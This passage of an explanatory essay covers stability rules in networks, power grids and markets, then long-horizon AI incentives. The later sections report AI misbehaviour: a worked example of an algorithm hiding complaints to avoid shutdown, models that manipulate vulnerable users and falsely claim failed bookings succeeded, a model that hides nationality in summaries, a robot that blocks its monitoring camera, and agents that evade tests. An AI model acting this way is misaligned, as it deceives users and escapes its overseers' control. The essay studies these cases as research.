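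In *Analysis of the increase and decrease algorithms for congestion avoidance* (1989), Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain showed that senders come to use a shared link efficiently and fairly, whatever their starting rates, if each raises its rate by a fixed amount when there is room and cuts it by a fixed proportion when there isn't.

Suppose two senders share a link that carries 100 megabits a second. One sends at 10 and the other at 70, and each adds 10 per round until their combined rate exceeds the limit. They reach 20 and 80, which fills the link, and then 30 and 90, which overloads it. Both then halve their rates, to 15 and 45, which cuts the gap between them from 60 to 30. Each later overload halves the gap again, so they soon send at almost the same rate.

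Adding 10 to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, while halving both rates halves it. If the senders each subtracted 30 after an overload, their rates would fall from 30 and 90 to 0 and 60, and the gap would stay at 60. If they raised their rates by the same percentage instead of the same amount, the faster one would stay seven times as fast.

Keeping the rates fair leaves some capacity unused. Once the two rates are equal, the total cycles through 60, 80, 100 and 120, so without a queue to smooth the flow, the link would carry 85 on average. Chiu and Jain also explain why senders should avoid running a network too close to its limit. As load grows, throughput rises up to a point they call the knee, then levels off while delays increase. Past a further point, the cliff, throughput collapses.

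Their proof assumes that every sender receives the same signal, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call a well-known unrealistic assumption. If two senders are at 30 and 90, the router might discard a packet from the slower one only. That sender would drop to 15, and the gap would grow from 60 to 75. The faster sender should usually lose packets more often because it sends more of them, but real connections don't converge as neatly as those in the example.

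The five users of the pool could borrow this rule. Suppose each starts by taking 5 units, adds 1 whenever the pool has refilled to 100, and halves its harvest whenever it hasn't. They reach 11 units each, find only 90 units in the next round, and cut back. In the long run they take about 38 units a round, three quarters of the sustainable 50, and none of them needs to know how fast the stock grows. If the stock grows by only half each round instead of doubling, they take about 26 units a round out of a possible 33. But if they all started at 20 units, they would empty the pool before anyone received a signal to cut back.

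### New algorithms and senders that cheat

A sender can get more of the link by ignoring the rule. If one of the two senders holds its rate at 90, the other overloads the link each time it reaches 20 and has to drop back to 10. An app can also cheat more subtly by opening several connections at once. With nine connections, it would get about 90% of a link shared with an app that has one.

Algorithms can share a link unfairly without being designed to. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes the discovery, published in 1994 with an algorithm called Vegas, that rising delay reveals congestion before any packets are lost. Vegas slows down when delay rises, while a conventional sender keeps speeding up until it loses a packet, so Vegas gets less of the link. By contrast, Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single connection using the first version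 of Google's BBR could take about 40% of a link it shared with 16 conventional connections, when an equal share would have been 6%.

In March 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, updated its advice on new congestion control algorithms. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst) recommends that designers test an algorithm on many kinds of network path and show that it works efficiently without harming existing traffic. Designers should also check that it prevents congestion collapse, keeps queues and losses low, and shares a link fairly with both copies of itself and older algorithms. Testing it only against copies would miss the problem with BBR, because copies of a greedy algorithm can share a link equally with each other.

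The IETF can refuse to approve an algorithm, but it can't stop a company from using it. A company that writes both an app and the software on its servers can change how they send data without asking anyone. The rule has probably lasted because a few operating systems handle most connections and few users change the settings.

Network operators have a stronger remedy in *fair queueing*, in which a router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves the queues in turn. On the link of 100, the sender that keeps transmitting at 90 would get 50 whenever the other needed its half, and the router would discard the excess, so the first sender would gain nothing by exceeding its share. Fair queueing works only where an operator has installed it, and an app with nine connections can still get nine turns unless the router groups connections by user.

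### Solar panels that would have switched off together

Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz when generation matches consumption. The frequency rises when there is too much generation and falls when there is too little. Every device on the grid can measure the frequency, and in Germany a badly designed response to it created a danger.

German rules that took effect in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Döring, an energy consultant, notes that solar power was negligible at the time. Switching off is a reasonable response to too much power, and the rule was harmless for any single rooftop system.

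*Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the grid engineers' association FNN, counts about 315,000 installations that needed new settings, with a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts. Europe's shared reserve is up to 3 gigawatts, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi). If all 9 gigawatts had been generating when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, a small surplus would have become a shortage of several gigawatts within moments, and the ministry could not rule out a power failure.

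The inverters, which convert solar panels' direct current for the grid, were all set to switch off at the same frequency, much as ten funds might all set their selling limit at 99 euros. FNN considered two fixes. One makes each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. The other gives different types of inverter different cut-off frequencies, so that they switch off one group at a time. With a reduction of 40% per hertz above 50.2 hertz, the slope in the German standard for new systems, 9 gigawatts of solar power would fall by only 0.36 gigawatts at 50.3 hertz.

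Germany ordered the inverter changes in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), an ordinance that took effect on 26 July 2012. The guide *System Stability Regulation* explains that transmission companies listed the inverters and the change each one needed, and local grid operators had to make the changes. According to the ministry, grid operators also had to pay for them. Rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt.

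According to Döring, three years were allowed for the work. *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (pv magazine, August 2014) reported delays because network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers all had to cooperate. The work would have been far cheaper if the original rule had required a gradual response. Clean Energy Wire reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped steady the frequency in some cases.

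### Data centres that leave the grid

Data centres in the United States have since caused the opposite problem. When they suddenly stop drawing power, the grid has too much of it, so frequency and voltage rise.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs an event in Virginia on 10 July 2024, when a failed lightning arrestor caused a fault on a power line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line. The fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds. None lasted more than 66 milliseconds, and the protective equipment worked correctly each time.

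Data centres switch to batteries during such dips, and most return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many also count the dips, and typically move the whole site to backup power after three in a minute, until staff reconnect it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared and didn't return for hours. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts in total, which Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* attributes to 60 data centres.

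NERC found the event less serious than that headline suggests. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7% above normal. Neither threatened the grid, although operators had to bring the voltage down. NERC was more concerned about what would happen as data centres grew.

Another loss followed in the same area in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts it at about 1,500 megawatts, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* cites NERC's chief engineer for a figure of 1,800 megawatts.

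On 22 July 2026, another correctly cleared fault in Virginia led to a loss of about 3,800 megawatts of demand, the largest PJM has seen. The first data centres to disconnect had been using 2,970 megawatts. Their disconnection raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too (the two figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total). Each group was protecting its own equipment. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for PJM, Wharton (2026) gives the likely cause as poor *ride-through*, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

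### Rules for riding through

Texas has gone furthest in requiring ride-through from data centres. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out a rule that the state's utility commission approved on 9 July 2026 and that took effect on 1 August. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. The rule tells large computing sites how long they must stay connected at each level of voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
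|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | Continuous |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Under the Texas rule, a site may draw less power during a deep voltage dip but must generally return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It may not disconnect just because it has counted several dips that it had to ride through. If its equipment can't work without such a counter, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. In Virginia in 2024, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, so a site that met the Texas rule would have stayed connected.

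The owner of a site that fails has 90 days to find the cause, 90 more to write a plan and normally 180 to carry it out. If ERCOT sees an imminent risk, it can disconnect the site until the owner proves that the problem is solved.

The rule exempts sites that were already running by 14 November 2025, and some whose owners had signed their agreements by then, unless they make substantial changes. ERCOT has counted 28 occasions since the start of 2023 on which large computing sites shed at least 100 megawatts, according to Utility Dive. Many of those sites are presumably exempt, so the rule will do more to stop the problem growing than to remove it.

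Industry groups objected that ERCOT had no authority over ordinary electricity customers. The commission's staff replied that the commission's approval of the rule gave ERCOT that authority. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, put the cost of dedicated batteries at more than $1.6 million per megawatt, or $160 million for a 100-megawatt site. That estimate comes from a group that would have to pay, and the rule doesn't require batteries, but the externality is real. The site bears the cost of staying connected, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid.

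National rules are arriving more slowly. On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing sites by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted them to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). This first set will not include minimum ride-through times, which PJM expects in 2027.

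Rather than wait, PJM (2026) asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own ride-through requirements from 16 January 2027. Unlike the Texas rule, they would cover existing sites, which would have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such demand and forecasts additions of up to 30 gigawatts by 2030, so exempting existing sites would leave out a large part of the problem.

### Stopping the market

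Most large stock exchanges have a *circuit breaker*, which halts trading after a large price movement. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

A trading halt interrupts a chain of sales, which gives buyers time to arrive and people time to check what their programs are doing. It stops buyers and sellers at the same time, as the five-second halt did in the 2010 flash crash.

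The obvious danger is that people rush to sell before the halt. Suppose the index is down 6%, trading halts at 7%, and an investor needs cash within minutes. Normally she might wait for a better price, but a halt could leave her unable to sell, so she sells now, and her sale brings the halt closer. Economists call this a *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues derive it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) from a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

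China's stock market circuit breaker seems to have added to the selling it was meant to contain in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. Both halts occurred on 4 January, its first day of use, and again on 7 January, when prices reached the second limit within a minute or two of trading resuming. Regulators then suspended the scheme. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone who hadn't sold before the first halt had good reason to sell quickly after it. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about the currency, so it's unclear how much of the fall the circuit breaker caused.

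American evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. The 7% limit halted trading on four days. The index did not go on to fall 13% on any of them, although it ended one about 12% down. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group was judging its members' own rules, and we can't observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

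Halting trading in a security can cause trouble even when it protects that security. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket couldn't do so while the fund or some of the shares it held weren't trading.

### Auctions that make speed less useful

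Circuit breakers are rarely triggered, but some trading algorithms cause a smaller harm all day by racing one another. On most exchanges, the first order to arrive wins. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 100.01 euros and news makes it worth 100.06. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer loses the race nine times out of ten and recovers the money by charging everyone a wider spread between buying and selling prices.

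*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examined trading in two products that both track the S&P 500. When the price of one moved before the other, a fast firm could profit from the difference. As competition made firms buy faster equipment between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed.

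They propose *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carries out all matching orders at a single price. This gives the dealer time to cancel. If it doesn't, the nine others have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards 100.06. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last 0.1% of the interval.

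Later evidence suggests that the races are expensive. Using messages from the London Stock Exchange, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill estimated in 2022 that races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume in the largest British shares, and that eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. They did not measure the effect of auctions.

Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions as their main way of trading, and Taiwan's, which ran one every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to remove the advantage of speed. If only one exchange adopted batch auctions, it might also lose traders who need to buy in one market and sell in another at the same instant. Another drawback is that prices respond to news only when the next auction closes.

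Batch auctions do little to prevent a chain of sales when many funds are set to sell as the price falls. If the ten funds with limits from 99 down to 90 euros traded in auctions every tenth of a second, the same chain could unfold one auction at a time and finish in about a second. That might be long enough for buyers' algorithms to react, but not for people. Auctions reduce the reward for speed, but market operators who also worry about chain reactions still need a circuit breaker.

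### What the rules that work have in common

The more successful rules prescribe how participants should respond to a sign of stress they can measure, and are backed by a body that can test for compliance or exclude those who don't comply.

| System | Signal | Prescribed response | Testing or exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Lost packets or rising delay | Cut sharply, then increase slowly | The IETF reviews designs, and network operators can isolate connections |
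| European solar power | Rising frequency | Reduce output in stages | Grid operators set connection requirements |
| Texas data centres | Voltage and frequency at the site | Stay connected within set limits | ERCOT can disconnect a site |
| US share trading | Fall in the S&P 500 | Stop trading | Exchanges halt everyone |

Germany's old rule for solar panels had all of these features and was still dangerous. The frequency was easy to measure, the response was clear, and grid operators could insist on it, but the response was safe only for one installation, not for hundreds of thousands. A rule therefore also has to be safe when everyone obeys it at the same moment. A rule that passes this test may no longer be safe as the technology spreads, so the body in charge has to repeat the test.

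The required response also depends on what the system lacks. Internet senders need to send less when a link is overloaded, while data centres on the Virginia grid needed to stay connected. Participants left to themselves would tend to do the opposite, because resending a packet or switching to backup power protects their own service.

Content platforms have no comparable arrangement for the attention they share. Two apps that send the same person too many notifications don't receive a common signal when she starts to ignore both, and no rule sets how far they should cut back. The makers of phone operating systems could come closest to providing such an arrangement, since they can see how often people dismiss each app's notifications and can limit how many it sends.

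## Can planning for the long run make an algorithm more dangerous?

An algorithm can persuade people, unlike fish, to change their habits, so one that plans a year ahead can raise its later payoffs by altering its audience as well as by looking after it.

Suppose a video site shows Carla 100 clips a week. She clicks on 30% of documentaries and 20% of angry political clips. If the site shows her only political clips, she gets used to them, and her click rate rises by 8 percentage points a week until it reaches 60%. A year of documentaries brings 1,560 clicks and a year of political clips brings 3,000.

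A myopic algorithm given Carla's current click rates shows her documentaries. An algorithm that is also given how her taste will change, and maximises clicks over the whole year, shows her political clips, even though they get fewer clicks in the first two weeks. With weekly discounting over an indefinite future, the algorithm switches to political clips when the discount factor rises above about 0.57.

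The myopic algorithm can also change her taste. If she already clicked on 31% of political clips, it would show her those, and her taste would shift in the same way. But it would never give up a click today to cause that shift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's term "steering" covers both cases, but only the algorithm with the longer horizon has an incentive to steer.

The same reasoning applies to oversight. Say an algorithm earns 10 a week, and each week there is a 10% chance that user complaints lead its operator to switch it off for good. It could spend 5 once to hide the complaints and remove that risk. A myopic algorithm leaves the complaints visible, because it would net 10 this week that way and only 5 if it hid them. An algorithm that plans for the long run with a weekly discount factor of 0.95 hides them, because hiding them is worth 195 and leaving them visible is worth about 69.

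### How selection can restore the incentive

Even when the discount factor is set to zero, training can bring back an algorithm's incentive to change its own input data. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, where the shift is this change in the data.

In one test, the algorithm chooses between two actions each round: "defect", which pays more immediately, and "cooperate", which improves the next round. For example, defecting might add 0.5 now, while cooperating adds 1 to the next payoff. With these payoffs, a myopic algorithm should always defect, even though always cooperating would earn twice as much in the long run. If it cooperates, something in its training must be rewarding it for changing its own future.

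In some of the experiments, an outer program trained many copies of the algorithm and periodically replaced weak performers with copies of strong ones. Each copy still learned from immediate payoffs, but the outer program tended to keep copies that happened to cooperate because they collected more payoff over the whole period. Plain Q-learning also sometimes failed the test. In a simulated recommender, strong versions of this two-level training improved their scores by changing the users.

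The remedy was to keep moving the copies between environments, so that when one copy improved the next round, another copy got the benefit. With this change, the algorithms passed the test.

A company can act as the outer program without meaning to. If it tries twenty myopic recommenders for a year and keeps the one with the best retention, it may pick the one that has changed its users the most. Long experiments are still worth running because they are the best way to discover slow damage, but staff need to ask why a version won. When Google gained in the long run from showing fewer ads, it could explain that people had become more willing to click because the ads were better, which is a more reassuring reason than a new compulsion.

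### Which of Carla's preferences should count?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to restrain steering directly. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to learn how users' preferences change, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change them before deployment. They also defined a range of "safe shifts". One candidate for a safe shift is the way users' preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence.

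In simulations, recommenders with a penalty for leaving the safe range avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The researchers could check their estimates because they knew the simulated users' true preferences, whereas a real platform can observe only what people do. It would also struggle to tell how Carla would have changed without it, since her friends use the same site and talk about what they saw there.

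In a later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues ask which of a person's judgements an algorithm should serve when their preferences change. Suppose Carla would at first rate a year of documentaries 8 out of 10 and a year of political clips 3. After a year of political clips, she would rate the clips 9 and the documentaries 4. Compared with showing her documentaries, the site has left her 5 points worse off by her original ratings but 5 points better off by her new ones.

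The same numbers could describe a pop fan who comes to love jazz. An objective based on her original ratings would stop a music service from introducing her to it, while an objective based on her later ratings would reward any manipulation that worked. Requiring recommendations to score well on both sets of ratings would block the jazz as well as the political clips.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious. Shortening the planning horizon helped only partly. The jazz and rage cases probably differ in how the change came about and whether Carla would endorse it with full information, neither of which appears in a record of clicks or ratings.

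### Manipulation that pays at once

A short horizon also fails to prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on approval from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings.

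The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval. One told a simulated recovering addict to take a little of the drug to get through the week. Models that helped with bookings learned to claim success when the booking had failed. These responses could earn approval within the conversation, long before a real user would have relapsed or arrived at a restaurant to find they had no table.

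Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. This can be hard to detect from an average score. Suppose all users rate an honest answer 0.6, while vulnerable users rate a manipulative one 0.9 and the others rate it 0.2. Manipulating everyone would lower the average to 0.214, but manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would raise it from 0.6 to 0.606. A company would hardly notice that increase on a dashboard, even though the reward from vulnerable users had risen by half.

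Adding safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad answers, worked in some settings but backfired in others. In those cases, the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers decided how susceptible they would be, so the results don't measure how often real users would reward manipulation. They do show that a model can learn to manipulate without planning beyond the conversation. In a milder real case, GPT-4o flattered users after OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training. The delay between answer and reward was just as short.

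A longer horizon can help here, as hindsight ratings did with shopping advice. The effect depends on when the person can discover the harm. The algorithm is rewarded for deception if its horizon ends before that point, and gains a reason to prevent the discovery if its horizon extends far beyond it.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Planned manipulation is easier to see in markets, because researchers can compare an asset's price with its true value. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey, describes work by Shearer and colleagues (2023) in which a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading others about market conditions.

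Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, have studied several such agents at once. Knowledge at Wharton publicised the research in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with three main groups. A few large speculators have information about an asset's value. *Positive-feedback investors* buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but constraints prevent them from eliminating it.

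Suppose good news makes a share worth 105 euros instead of 100. If the speculators compete to trade on the news, they quickly push the price to 105 and earn little. If they keep buying until it reaches 108, trend-followers join in and push it to 112. The speculators then sell to the trend-followers as the price falls back to 105. A speculator who bought at an average of 104 and sold at 109 has made 5 euros a share, and a trend-follower who paid 110 has lost 5.

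This plan is hard to sustain without an agreement, for two reasons that Dou sets out:

- *Time inconsistency*: when the price reaches 112, each speculator does better by selling before the others, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does.
- *Weak punishment*: if one speculator departs from the plan and no large bubble forms, the others have little with which to punish it.

The researchers had already studied a simpler kind of Q-learning, which only reacts to past results. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that speculators using it often learned to trade less aggressively against one another, which raised their profits and made the market less liquid. For the newer study, the researchers added a planning module that lets an algorithm predict how its current trades will change the conditions it faces later.

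The planning speculators learned, without communicating, to inflate the price together and then unwind their positions. Their strategies used *price triggers*, rules that change how a speculator trades when the price passes some threshold, for example by having it trade aggressively to punish another speculator for deviating from the shared strategy. When feedback trading was strong, the speculators converged on creating and exploiting bubbles, including negative bubbles, which push a price below its true value. Reactive Q-learning did not produce this pattern. In a presentation of the results, Goldstein (2026) describes the reversal as crash-like and reports higher volatility.

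The comparison varies how well the speculators foresee the effects of their trades, which is not quite the same as varying how much they value later profits. A patient algorithm that can't predict trend-followers can't exploit them, so a designer can't judge the risk from the discount factor alone.

The idea is older than these algorithms. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators may amplify the trades of positive-feedback investors. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. Theory and simulation agree, which makes the mechanism more credible but does not show how common it is.

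Goldstein argues that such experiments transfer well to real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, have no awareness of being in a laboratory. But even if the speculators are realistic, the investors around them may not be. Real trend-followers who lost money in every bubble might change their strategy or run out of funds, and a bank would be reluctant to let an algorithm make thousands of losing trades on a live market while it learned. Goldstein illustrates the bubble with a chart but gives no figure for the extra volatility, so the study is better evidence that planners can find this strategy than of how much damage it would do.

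Detection can at least make manipulation less profitable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also reports an experiment by Wang and Wellman (2020) on *spoofing*, or placing misleading orders. As the researchers refined their detector, the manipulator adapted to evade it, but its spoofing became less effective as a result.

### Approval in place of foresight

Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2025) describe *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that keeps the algorithm's horizon short. An overseer accounts for the future by judging whether each step seems likely to help in the long run.

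Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate payoff and the discounted payoffs that follow. MONA credits it only with the immediate payoff, rₜ, and the overseer's approval, aₜ:

rₜ + aₜ

The algorithm can still take part in a long project, because the overseer approves of steps that prepare for later ones. But it gains nothing from a preparatory step whose purpose the overseer can't see. The terminal condition on the chemical reactor worked similarly, by assigning a value to the state at the end of a one-minute plan.

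In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software to pass them. Suppose easy tests get an approval score of 0.5 and lead to code that always passes, for a later reward of 1, while thorough tests get 0.8 and lead to a later reward of 0.6. Ordinary training adds approval and later reward, so it favours easy tests, by 1.5 to 1.4. MONA scores the test-writing step on approval alone, so it favours thorough tests, by 0.8 to 0.5. In the actual experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests, and MONA avoided this.

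The second experiment split a loan decision into two steps. A model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan. The rewards favoured decisions biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in the wording of the summary and use it in the second step. Under MONA, the summary earned no credit for making the later decision easier, and the model did not learn to encode the nationality.

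In the third experiment, a simulated robot had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. The robot could get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in several others. A robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, while the one trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

In each case the ordinary algorithm could earn more reward than MONA. Giving up that extra reward helps when the reward is faulty, but it hurts performance when the reward is sound, because MONA can't learn a good strategy that looks pointless to the overseer. If a chess program sacrificed its queen for an advantage twenty moves later, an overseer who couldn't see that far ahead would mark the move down. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on how good the overseer is, and the overseer often understands the tasks worth delegating less well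 than the algorithm does.

MONA also does not prevent manipulation that works in a single step. An overseer who likes flattery will approve of it immediately, as the simulated users did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The timing of approval also matters. An overseer who waits to see how a plan turns out before rewarding its steps puts long-run results back into the algorithm's objective. A developer does the same by training fifty MONA agents and keeping whichever earns the most over a year.

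The three experiments were small, and the researchers built each one around a known trick. The results support the claim that cutting the link between steps removes the incentive for multi-step tricks, but they can't show whether an overseer could guide a month of research or the running of a company by approving one step at a time.

### The proposal to restrict long-term planners

Developers can choose whether to use MONA. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, that the law should prohibit the most capable systems from instead choosing plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. If people can withhold such an agent's reward, a capable enough agent can secure more reward by removing their control over it. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents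 in general.

Cohen and colleagues consider testing, the usual safeguard, unreliable for agents that can plan around their overseers. Such an agent can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If it doesn't recognise the test and tries to escape control, the test itself may be dangerous. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to make them. According to a summary of their article, they also propose mandatory reporting.

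The proposal is aimed at systems able to deceive people and resist correction, where a mistake might be permanent. It is a much stronger step than regulating recommenders or trading programs, most of which would fall below any plausible capability threshold. It also isn't aimed at a fishery program that plans thirty years ahead but can only set catch limits.

An inspector can't easily determine a system's planning horizon. A language model trained one answer at a time has learned from human writing about plans, so a user can ask it for a ten-year strategy and connect it to software that carries out the steps. Even then, its developer could truthfully report a short training horizon. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which an authority could check against a log. But the length of a sequence is a crude guide to danger,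 since an agent might take a thousand steps to back up a company's files and only one to delete them.

Critics can also object that the argument is hard to refute, because if good behaviour in a test may be a disguise, no test result counts in a system's favour. Cohen and colleagues can reply that this is their point, and that a society facing an irreversible loss needn't wait for proof. The disagreement is then about how likely such agents are to seek control, and whether researchers can find evidence other than behaviour, for example by examining a model's internal workings. Someone who expects no reassurance on either question has good reason to support a ban.

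A ban would have drawbacks even if the danger is real. Long-term planning is useful for building power grids and developing medicines, and a country that gave it up alone would lose those benefits while developers elsewhere carried on. Controls on computing resources would need cooperation between governments and would become harder to enforce if the necessary hardware became cheaper.

### Who should hold the long view?

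Some person or program has to plan ahead, or the system will degrade, as the pool does when five users take 11 units each. The danger of giving that job to the optimiser depends on what it can change. A program that manages a battery reserve can plan over years with little risk if it can only charge and discharge the battery, because it can raise later payoffs only by managing the electricity better. If it can also write messages to customers and reports to its supervisors, it can raise those payoffs by changing what these people want or know.

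For systems made of people, there is a good case for letting the algorithm pick today's clips or trades while people who can't gain from manipulating the audience set the limits and decide which long-run changes are acceptable. The controllers that steered a music service towards a monthly target for local artists worked in roughly this way. They could move songs up and down the ranking, but they couldn't raise their score by lowering the target.

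Keeping the optimiser myopic doesn't by itself stop it from changing users for profit. If a site rewards each recommendation immediately with a prediction of next year's retention, a completely myopic algorithm will turn Carla into a viewer of political clips as soon as doing so raises that prediction. The reward already accounts for the long-term effects, and nobody reviews the change. An overseer has to be able to recognise that changing Carla would be profitable and still reject the change.

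The people in charge may not want to intervene. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's revenue has a shorter horizon than many algorithms. If the bonus depends on next year's retention instead, the manager has reason to approve of Carla's new habit, because it improves retention, which is also why the algorithm produced it.

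## When is a stable outcome the wrong goal?

A manager may welcome Carla's new habit because it keeps her on the site, and two shops may welcome a market in which neither ever cuts its prices. Both situations can last for years while harming Carla and the shops' customers.

Economists say two shops are engaged in *collusion* if each keeps its price high because it expects the other to punish a price cut. People usually arrange this by talking to each other, and competition law forbids such agreements. Pricing algorithms may be able to learn to collude without any agreement.

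### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two Q-learning sellers. In each round, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the round before. They cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to collude.

Each unit costs 1 euro to supply. The products differ slightly, so the equilibrium price in a single round is above cost, at about 1.47 euros. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured collusion by the *profit gain*,

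Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller once learning has settled, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly. Competition gives a Δ of 0 and perfect collusion a Δ of 1. The researchers varied how fast the sellers learned and how much they experimented, and Δ was always between 0.7 and 0.9.

To test why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. Under their demand formula, with 1,000 potential customers, each seller earns about 323 euros a round when both charge 1.78. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns 355 that round. Its rival then drops to about 1.54, and if both charge that, each earns 250. The seller therefore gains 32 euros in the round when it cuts its price, but loses 73 in the next round alone. Prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover, and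 the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

When the researchers lowered these sellers' discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell from 0.85 to 0.16, little more than the 0.12 that would result from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Δ rose slightly at even lower discount factors, probably because the discount factor also affects how fast the sellers learn. Giving more weight to future profit, which helps a sole owner preserve a fishery, therefore also helps these sellers overcharge their customers.

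Extra competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Learning took 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings, or about eight years at five minutes a round. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but when Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, Δ dropped to about 0.2. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

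### Punishment or habit?

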